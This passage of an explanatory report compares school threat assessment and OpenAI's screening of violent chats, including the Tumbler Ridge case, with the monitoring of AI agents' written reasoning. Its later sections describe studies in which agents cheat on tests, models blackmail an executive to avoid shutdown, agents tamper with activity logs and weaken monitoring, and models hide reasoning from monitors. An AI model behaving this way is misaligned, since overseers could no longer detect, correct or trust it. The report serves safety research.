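|---|---|---|
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
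| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |
| Counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with the pupil's parents | 75% | 55% |
| Victim's parents informed | 79% | 81% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the pupil's sex and race, the type of school and the severity of the threat. Among the trained schools, those that more closely followed the guidelines suspended fewer pupils and provided more counselling.

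These results show that a single day of training can change how schools treat pupils who make threats, but not that it prevents violence. Only seven of the 201 pupils carried out their threat, too few for the researchers to compare the groups. To have a good chance of detecting that a programme had halved that rate, each group in a trial would need about 1,300 pupils who had made threats. To detect a halving of serious injuries from the rate in the Florida study, each group would need more than 17,000.

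The outcomes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the workshop had told staff to provide counselling and avoid long suspensions, and the principals who reported the outcomes knew whether their schools had been trained. Still, the result matters for false alarms because the trained schools removed far fewer pupils, most of whom were presumably harmless. The trial found no sign that this had made anyone less safe, though it was too small to rule that out.

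### Later results

In the first follow-up, Cornell and Lovegrove checked whether Black and White pupils had benefited equally. They found no significant difference, but with 146 Black pupils and 48 White ones, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also compared 971 Virginia schools that used the guidelines with 824 that didn't. The schools using them had 19% fewer long-term suspensions and 8% fewer short-term ones. These schools had chosen to use the guidelines, so some may have been moving away from harsh discipline anyway.

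Virginia made threat assessment compulsory in its public schools in 2013. The National Institute of Justice's *Student Threat Assessment* (2021) reports that pupils made no attempt to carry out the threat in about 97% of cases, and that no case ended in serious injury. But Virginia's public schools had not had serious violence for many years, so the programme had little room to reduce it. Nearly a quarter of schools reported no formal threat assessments in 2017–2018.

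Results from elsewhere are mixed. CNA (2026) cites a survey of 121 Californian high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. Most of the favourable research also comes from one group. *Holding collaboration together* reports that a systematic review of research on schools found that 18 of 23 articles concerned some version of the Virginia guidelines. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2024) discloses that Cornell has a financial interest in the training. The trial should still count as evidence because it used random assignment, but independent researchers should repeat it.

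Schools also don't see everything that happens. In a survey of 3,756 high school students that Cornell and Lovegrove cite, 12% said someone had threatened them at school in the past month, and they had reported only 26% of those threats. A school may count a case as resolved when the pupil is still making threats but is more careful about who hears them.

### Harm to people who were never dangerous

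The case for acting on weak signs depends on a response that helps the person and places little burden on them. The Learning Policy Institute reports concerns that badly run assessments may traumatise vulnerable pupils, or lead schools to exclude them and treat them as criminals. Police action seems to be uncommon, however. It followed 1% and 1.8% of assessments in two large studies that CNA cites.

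Academic harm is harder to measure. *How prevalent are adverse academic outcomes following a school threat assessment?* (2025) followed 2,287 Florida high school students after an assessment. These students dropped out at about the same rate as other students and failed fewer state tests. Among them, Black students and students who had made substantive threats were at greater risk of poor academic outcomes. The assessment may have contributed to this, but some of these students were probably already struggling.

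Medicine tolerates many false alarms when a warning leaves the patient free to decide what to do. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* gives the example of the exercise ECG, a heart test that doctors use routinely although only 13.5% of the people it flags go on to have a cardiac event. But psychiatric patients whom doctors judge likely to be violent can lose their liberty on evidence that may be no better.

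A low-risk label can also do harm by reassuring people. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of psychiatric patients in which 95% of those classed as high risk did not die by suicide, while 44% of those who did had not been classed as high risk. Clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide in patients they class as low risk. A school that calls a threat transient, or a company that clears a flagged session, can make the same mistake, so neither should treat the decision as final.

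### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

False alarms also affect the people who check them. The psychiatrist who took no action over Charles Whitman was used to hearing students talk about violence. If the invented company divided its 10,000 flags among 20 reviewers, at least ten reviewers would never see a hostile session. They would have good reason to expect the next flag to be harmless too, and might read it less carefully.

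Laboratory research suggests that this is a real risk. People who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Encouraging them to report more targets helps, but they also raise more false alarms, which cause problems in cancer screening and airport security. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that people who searched accurately when targets were common also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. The correlation was modest, at −0.32, but an organisation might use a search test with common targets to choose its reviewers. Reading an agent's log is a different task from searching an image, so the effect may be weaker or stronger there.

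## What happened when companies looked for violent intent in people's questions to chatbots?

Police seldom know what someone was asking or reading before an attack, but a company that runs a chatbot can read every question in order. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, searches these records for signs of violence. In June 2025 it flagged a user who went on to kill eight people in February 2026. The dispute over what it should have done has revealed much about how such screening works.

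ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by early 2026 and handled more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to company figures reported by Mother Jones (2026). Staff can read only a tiny fraction of these, so software screens them first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when the software flags an account, a trained reviewer examines the conversation, the text around it and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, where staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria". If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

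As described, this resembles structured professional judgment. But a threat assessor can also talk to the person's family, teachers and employer, while OpenAI's reviewers probably know nothing about the user beyond what is in the account. OpenAI declined to answer Mother Jones's written questions about how it handles cases of violence risk, which makes it hard to compare its criteria with a tool such as the TRAP-18.

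### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after she described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, and management decided against it. The company banned the account for what it called "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

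OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. OpenAI also said that it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

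On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. The RCMP confirmed that the company had contacted them only after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

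OpenAI then discovered that she had used a second account. The company already had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found this account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to improve the system and also wrote that, under OpenAI's newer criteria, the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

The old threshold fits poorly with what threat assessors know about planned attacks. Planning often takes months, so a company that waits for imminent danger will ignore most of that period. Attackers are often vague too. O'Leary acknowledged that a user may never mention "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible for this reason. But she was writing after the attack, and her statement that OpenAI would now report this account doesn't show how many harmless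 users it would also report under the looser criteria.

### What the lawsuits allege

Nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI flagged the account, considered calling the police, decided not to, and banned the user. People disagree about what staff recommended, why the company's leaders decided as they did, and whether a call would have prevented the attack.

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to a news report on the website of the law firm Edelson. The plaintiffs contend that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies these claims. British Columbia's government sued separately in September and also alleges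 that company leaders overruled the safety team. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) counts the Tumbler Ridge suits among more than 50 that accuse OpenAI of harming consumers.

A coroner's inquest into the deaths will examine the part that AI played, how the shooter got her weapons, and whether state services failed, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

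A later Mother Jones investigation found that Van Rootselaar had imagined mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026). An analysis in The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) found that she had planned violence and role-played or imagined mass shootings in dozens of chats, and had pushed past ChatGPT's refusals.

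The timing of these messages matters a great deal. If she described plans before the ban, reviewers could have read them, and OpenAI's defence would depend largely on the word "imminent". Nobody at the company acted on what she typed into the second account, because they didn't know it was hers.

### Who could see which signs

The table compares the reported signs with what threat assessors look for. The details of her life outside ChatGPT come mainly from Mother Jones and from *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’* by the threat assessment practitioner Herberhold (2026). The messages to an online friend come from an October 2026 criminal complaint in which US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy to murder. The complaint's allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

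| Reported sign | Nearest thing assessors look for | Who could see it before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios of gun violence, described over several days in June 2025 | Leakage if she meant them, otherwise perhaps fixation | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Role-played or imagined shootings in dozens of chats | Fixation, and possibly identification with attackers | OpenAI, for chats on the account it had flagged |
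| Pushing past ChatGPT's refusals | Persistence, and probing of a safeguard | OpenAI, with the same limit |
| Suicidal thoughts, time in hospital, a fire she started at home, and guns in the house | Desperation, instability and access to weapons | Her family, and in part the police and health services |
| Photos of herself with guns, and a shooting game set in a shopping mall | Possibly identification | Other users of those websites |
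| Alleged messages about the attack, from November 2025 | Leakage and pathway behaviour | The friend |

The messages, if genuine, are the clearest evidence of a plan. They began about five months after the ban, on a messaging service that OpenAI doesn't run. In January 2026 she allegedly asked the friend whether he would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. So even careful reviewers in June 2025 may have had no particular school to warn.

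The information the companies did have was ambiguous. Herberhold has spent more than three years studying the "True Crime Community", an online fandom devoted to people who commit mass attacks. She found that some members have romantic feelings for an attacker and want no violence. Others admire attackers and imitate how they dress and write, but lack the ability to carry out an attack. A small number feel inspired to attack and believe they could. Herberhold argues that an interest in attackers doesn't by itself indicate intent, and that an assessor needs a cluster of signs.

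Herberhold placed Van Rootselaar in the most dangerous group, but only after the attack. Some of Herberhold's evidence would have looked ordinary beforehand, such as a photograph with a gun on the way to go hunting, and a video channel about hunting and firearms that the shooter's mother had recommended to friends. Fixation was also one of the weaker signs in the survey by Almond and colleagues.

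Role-play is even harder to interpret, because many people use chatbots to write violent fiction. Persisting after a refusal is also weaker evidence of intent with a chatbot than with a security guard, because rewording a request takes a few seconds and nobody is watching. A crime writer may do it several times in an evening. A user who returned to the same kind of killing for months, without any sign of a story, would be more worrying. OpenAI now says it looks for such patterns across conversations, since a single message may seem harmless.

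### Whether a report would have helped

The police already knew a lot about Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. The authorities said early on that these guns were not used in the attack, but a court filing reported in November 2026 claims that one of them was.

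A relative has said that the police returned the guns about a month before the shooting. If so, a report from OpenAI in June 2025 could have been on file when they decided whether to return them. An officer who knew about the chats as well as the guns would have had much more reason to refuse. This is the best argument that a report could have made a difference, though it assumes that the officer making the decision would have seen it. Even police who know of warning signs don't always act on them, as in Matti Saari's case.

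The ban did little to protect anyone. One threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and continue to refine their ideas. A source in Canadian law enforcement suspected that OpenAI had mainly wanted to limit its own risk. Banning users also makes them harder to monitor. Herberhold recommends that companies consider temporarily freezing an account and working with the police before deleting it, partly because the chats may be evidence.

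### Other attackers who used ChatGPT

Attackers in a few other cases also used ChatGPT. A man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told it about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. A student who wanted to avoid crowds might also ask about the student union, and the question looks sinister only alongside the others. He asked his final question three minutes before the shooting began, too late for any human reviewer to intervene. OpenAI identified the account after learning of the attack.

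A teenage boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months, including some about mass killings and hiding evidence. A reviewer would have had plenty of time to notice them. OpenAI hasn't commented publicly on the case.

Like the studies of attackers alone, these cases can't show how many harmless people type the same things. A Mother Jones reporter tested ChatGPT by asking how to keep a rifle in working order, as an attacker trying to hide their purpose might. ChatGPT gave detailed advice, and did so again when the reporter hinted at rapid shooting. The reporter considered this a failure of the safeguards, but sport shooters ask such questions too, and they would be most of the people a chatbot turned away if it refused to answer.

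### Privacy and the duty to warn

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a woman it calls Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Like someone keeping a diary, a person who writes to ChatGPT may not think of it as telling anyone, although the company can read every word. That may be why it is unclear whether a violent chat counts as leakage.

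Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they get. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Reporting may also discourage people who fear a police visit from confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them toward help. Someone who is carefully planning violence can also avoid being reported by moving to another service.

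The argument for a duty to warn is that only the company can see the chats. A classmate may be alarmed by a frightening post on social media and report it, but if the company doesn't report a frightening conversation with ChatGPT, nobody else will. Canadian authorities have vowed to require technology companies to report threats that develop on their platforms.

One precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which California's highest court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The plaintiffs in one of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits draw on the same idea when they call ChatGPT the shooter's "pseudo-therapist". But a therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and often knows who is in danger. OpenAI's reviewers had a few days of text and, by the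 company's account, saw no credible and imminent plan in it.

A legal duty that punished only missed attacks would also push companies to report almost anyone who wrote about violence. The duty would do less harm if the reports went to a threat assessment team that could gather more facts before anyone sent officers to a house. German worries about false alarms but also thinks a company should be liable if its product encourages people to do harm, so the two concerns are compatible.

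### What OpenAI changed

Some of the further changes OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 don't involve judging anyone's intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. A historian and an admirer of the attackers will get the same limited answer, so ChatGPT won't need to tell them apart. People can still ask how attacks affected the victims and how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will also lose practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing in their chats suggests violence.

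Other changes depend on reading the chats. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused when a user's recent conversations show warning signs of possible violence. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If it ends several of a user's chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. Parents with linked accounts already get an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on alerts for pauses too.

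In June 2025 OpenAI's staff were choosing between a ban and a call to the police. The newer measures give the company milder options, which it can justify on much weaker evidence because mistakes do less harm. A novelist whose chat is wrongly ended loses an evening's work, while a mistaken call to the police may bring armed officers to the novelist's door.

### What the referral count shows

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly one for every four million users. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so the figure can't show whether the looser criteria led to more reports. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI didn't break the number down either.

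The count doesn't measure accuracy, because it would be the same whether nearly all of those users had been planning an attack or none had. To judge the screening, outsiders would need to know what the police found in each case and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without OpenAI reporting them. The FBI's records of suspicious activity reports had a similar gap. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and could include these figures.

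Outsiders can measure some of the misses by planting test cases. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI had described these alerts as rare and meant for signs of acute distress. The test didn't cover violence, but researchers could run a similar one with invented threats. It would show how often the system misses an obvious case, though not how often it flags a harmless one.

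The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with millions of messages. Because real cases are so rare, even software that wrongly flagged only one query in a million would give them about 2,500 false alarms a day. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of the total, but with 800 million users that can still be a lot of people. A senior figure elsewhere in the industry thought that many AI executives overestimate how much of this work the technology can do.

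### Other companies and workplace accounts

Threat assessors told Mother Jones that urgent cases had involved chatbots other than ChatGPT, but wouldn't name them. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini drew a delusional man in Florida into "missions" and then encouraged his suicide. On one mission, according to the suit, he went armed to the area around Miami's airport. Google responded that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are imperfect. The suit is mainly about what the chatbot told him and doesn't reveal how Google decides when to call the police.

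AI companies also see much less of what people type at work. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, on plans that largely keep their conversations private from OpenAI. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source called them "a total blind spot" because AI companies sell such plans on the promise that they will rarely look. One threat assessor had handled about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence in corporate workplaces. The chats came to light only after investigators had started looking into the person.

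## Does an AI system's written reasoning reveal what it is planning?

OpenAI's reviewers can read only what a user chooses to type, but a developer that monitors its own AI agent can often read something closer to a plan, because the agent works out its next step in writing before acting. How much this text reveals depends on why the model writes it, and models have changed in this respect since 2025.

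### Leakage and working notes

A person who leaks a plan could have kept quiet, because telling a friend does nothing to advance the attack. Andrew Kehoe apparently told no one. Models write out their reasoning because it lets them solve harder problems, so the text is more like the rough working in a maths exam than a remark to a friend.

If a model can't finish a hard task without written working, it can't stay silent as Kehoe did, which helps a monitor. The monitor can also read every line, whereas people who hear a violent remark often keep it to themselves. But working notes contain what the writer needs for the task, which may not include the motive. The Christchurch attacker's planning included a budget that showed when his money would run out, and a stranger who found it would probably have seen nothing sinister in it.

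### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues based much of their 2025 case for monitoring on this practical need. Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading AI systems, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A transformer writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it passes information up through a fixed number of layers.
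2. A layer can draw on what lower layers worked out at earlier tokens, but nothing passes back down. A calculation in which every step depends on the one before will eventually reach the top layer and have nowhere to go.
3. The model can continue only by writing an intermediate result as a token, which it then reads from the bottom layer up like any other text.

A model therefore has to write down some of its reasoning when a task takes enough steps that depend on earlier ones, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. People may still be unable to understand the text, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think models don't do this by default, because they learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

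The argument matters most for the gravest harms. An agent that wanted to sabotage a project or copy itself to another computer would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. Korbak and colleagues think such plans probably require long reasoning.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't strictly need to. A monitor can use this reasoning, but it is less dependable than reasoning a model has to write out, because later training may change the tendency.

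### Where the argument fails

Some harmful acts take no planning. An agent with broad permissions could destroy a company's records with one command, and a monitor might find as little warning as a threat assessor finds before a punch in a bar. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. As people give agents more important work, an agent could do more harm in a single step.

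Even when a task requires long reasoning, the argument shows only that some of that reasoning must appear in the text. The part that would alarm a reader may be short enough for the model to do without writing it down.

Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct final answers, which does little to keep the reasoning readable. In earlier research, language models trained on such rewards sometimes drifted from ordinary English.

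New designs could also weaken monitoring by letting a model take more steps internally before it writes anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already makes some use of one such technique, recurrent depth, which passes information through some of the layers more than once. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the model, OpenAI believes this has done very little damage to monitoring so far.

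### What AI agents wrote in 2025

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provided some of the best early evidence that models state bad intentions openly. The researchers gave an agent partly finished programs and told it to make all the automated tests pass. The agent sometimes cheated, for instance by making the computer skip the tests. It often described its plan in plain English first, and in some cases wrote "Let's hack".

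OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, as a monitor, and it caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions than when it could read only the actions. With both, it missed hardly any of the cheating it caught from the actions alone. OpenAI expected the gap to widen as agents took on more complicated work. A deliberate bug in 10,000 lines of new code is hard to find, but much easier to find if the agent has written that it is about to plant one.

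*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), a broader OpenAI study, also found that monitors did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

The size of the advantage varied by model, however. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to the reasoning raised the share of GPT-5's misbehaviour that monitors caught by more than 50 percentage points, but it made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitors had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of the gap. They also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement.

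Blackmail is closer than cheating on a software test to planning to hurt someone. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In one scenario, an agent with access to the company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the agent down. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then explained why they would do it anyway.

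Whatever these sentences reveal about intent, the agent wrote them before sending the email, so a monitor could have blocked it. But the researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the study can't show how often an agent would behave like this in ordinary work.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes OpenAI's report that some of its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken monitoring inside the company. In these cases, the agents' written reasoning still revealed what they were doing.

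### What the hint experiments found

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' written reasoning often left out something that had influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

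Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Both models did badly by this standard. But monitorability is a less demanding standard, because it requires only that the reasoning contain enough information for a monitor to predict what the model will do. If an agent writes "I'll delete the logs now", a monitor can predict the deletion even if the agent gives no reason or a false one.

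The hint experiments were also a hard test of the models' openness, because a model can take a hint with almost no reasoning and so had no need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues object that tests of faithfulness typically use simple questions like these, and can't distinguish reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it only tends to write down.

Together with the coding study, these results suggest that a written plan to cheat is strong evidence of bad behaviour, at least when the agent isn't just considering the idea in order to reject it. They also suggest that reasoning that contains no such plan is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, particularly on an easy task. The same is true in threat assessment, where a leaked plan is a reason to act but many attackers never leak one.

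### What happens when developers penalise bad thoughts

If a monitor can spot a plan to cheat, a developer may want to use it in training and reduce the agent's reward whenever such a plan appears. OpenAI tried this in its 2025 study. The agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all the cheating that remained.

This makes sense because training rewarded the agent for passing the tests and penalized it for writing about cheating. The agent could avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, and training reinforced both. Similarly, a school that suspended every pupil who made a violent remark would probably hear fewer such remarks, partly because pupils who still intended violence had learned to keep quiet.

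OpenAI notes that the agent could get away with the cheating only because the monitor in this experiment checked its reasoning but not its actions. The penalty would probably have done less damage if the monitor had checked both.

Google later measured the same effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. When the model cheated, it failed to mention it 11.2% of the time at the start of training and 36.4% of the time by the end, after training had put pressure on the reasoning. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words connected with cheating became 61% less common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

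These figures show that the model's reasoning became less useful to a monitor as evidence during training, even though it would have looked more reassuring. If an honest run almost never mentions cheating, finding no mention of it at the start of training would have reduced the odds that the model had cheated by a factor of about nine (1 divided by 0.112). By the end, it would have reduced them by a factor of less than three.

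Developers can also influence the reasoning by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also affect the reasoning. If developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and fix the ones it catches, the cheating that remains after several rounds will tend to be the kind the monitor can't detect.

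OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning until they understand the effects better. Korbak and colleagues, however, think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made the model behave much better. It is hard to know that the loss is small, because a model that has begun to hide its intentions may look like one that has improved.

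### How well models control what they write

A model that could control what appeared in its reasoning would be harder to monitor, even without such training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested this ability in 13 models. The researchers gave the models over 13,000 tasks, each with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or to avoid certain words.

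The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, but kept breaking it. They complied only slightly more often when the researchers told them that someone was monitoring their reasoning, and less often when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI concluded that models probably couldn't disguise their reasoning well enough to pose a major risk at that time.

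That conclusion was out of date within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes newer figures from GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests of the model. In reasoning texts of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Two earlier OpenAI models did so much less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

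Some models may have had this ability for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the test existed, so nobody had measured or noticed how much control it has over its reasoning. Cheng reports that it has more control than any of the models available in October 2026.

Hiding a harmful aim is different from following an instruction about wording. OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use models that already had bad goals, which researchers can't easily arrange. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came a little closer to that by telling models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out in normal use.

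OpenAI has also looked for signs that Astra conceals its reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and has found none. It infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this with an analogy. A man plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read his notebook can still write down train times or the price of eggs in it, and these notes would help him even if none mentioned the revolution.

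This objection seems right, though incomplete. An innocent-looking note can help with a harmful plan, just as a tourist's question about a dam can help a saboteur. But a monitor of an AI agent can usually compare the notes with the agent's task and its later actions, which makes the notes more informative.

### Reasoning that models no longer write

The argument from necessity covers only tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and there are fewer of these every year. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of the tasks models could complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year.

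The latest results suggest a much larger jump. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises tests the institute ran on new models, some before release. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, while Astra solved problems that would take about 40. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken almost three years.

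The figure may be somewhat too high, because AISI warned when it first assessed Astra in September that the model might have seen some of the problems during training. But other companies have seen changes in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

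In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models did more reasoning without writing it down if their initial training had made them better at predicting text (measured as lower "perplexity"). Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could each increase a model's control over its reasoning.

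The finding on reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results from March, in which one small model's control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards, so developers can't yet assume that more reinforcement learning will make reasoning easier or harder to monitor.

The link between unwritten reasoning and text prediction is more worrying because nearly every improvement in language models depends on better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles evidence that models that predict text better consistently do more unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures on this link.

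Researchers disagree about whether this explains all of Astra's decline. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who later worked at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out deliberate pressure on the reasoning and changes to the model's design. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to fit earlier trends. The decline was also concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions.

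The dispute matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If OpenAI did something particular to Astra, the company could perhaps undo it in the next model. But every company that builds a more capable model will lose some ability to monitor the model's reasoning if capability is the main cause. Similar changes at Anthropic and Google make it more plausible that capability is a large part of the explanation, though they don't rule out other causes.

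Monitors can also read a model's actions, and a model has to act to do harm. OpenAI reported that action monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In AISI's tests, recent models got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did.

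AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The lead author, Taylor, had been fairly positive a few months before, writing in a personal comment on an AISI report from May 2026 that when AI systems deliberately do bad things "they can usually be caught", for example through their reasoning or because they admit it.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, companies report this information to the EU's AI Office.

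### Models that recognise a test

People usually try to make a good impression when something depends on an assessment. A parent in a custody dispute has a reason to describe a calm household, and a prisoner who wants parole has a reason to express remorse. Psychologists expect this, so some personality questionnaires include statements that hardly anyone can honestly accept, such as never having been angry, to identify people who describe themselves too favorably.

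AI models may do something similar if they can tell they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A threat assessor who heard a visitor ask about the cameras might take it as a sign of probing. A model's question about whether it is being tested is much weaker evidence of harmful intent if it comes up in almost every run. Even if every harmful run contained the question, a rate of 96% among harmless runs would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. The model may simply have noticed that the situation looks artificial. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic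 data and tool responses in their tests, because inconsistencies can reveal a test.

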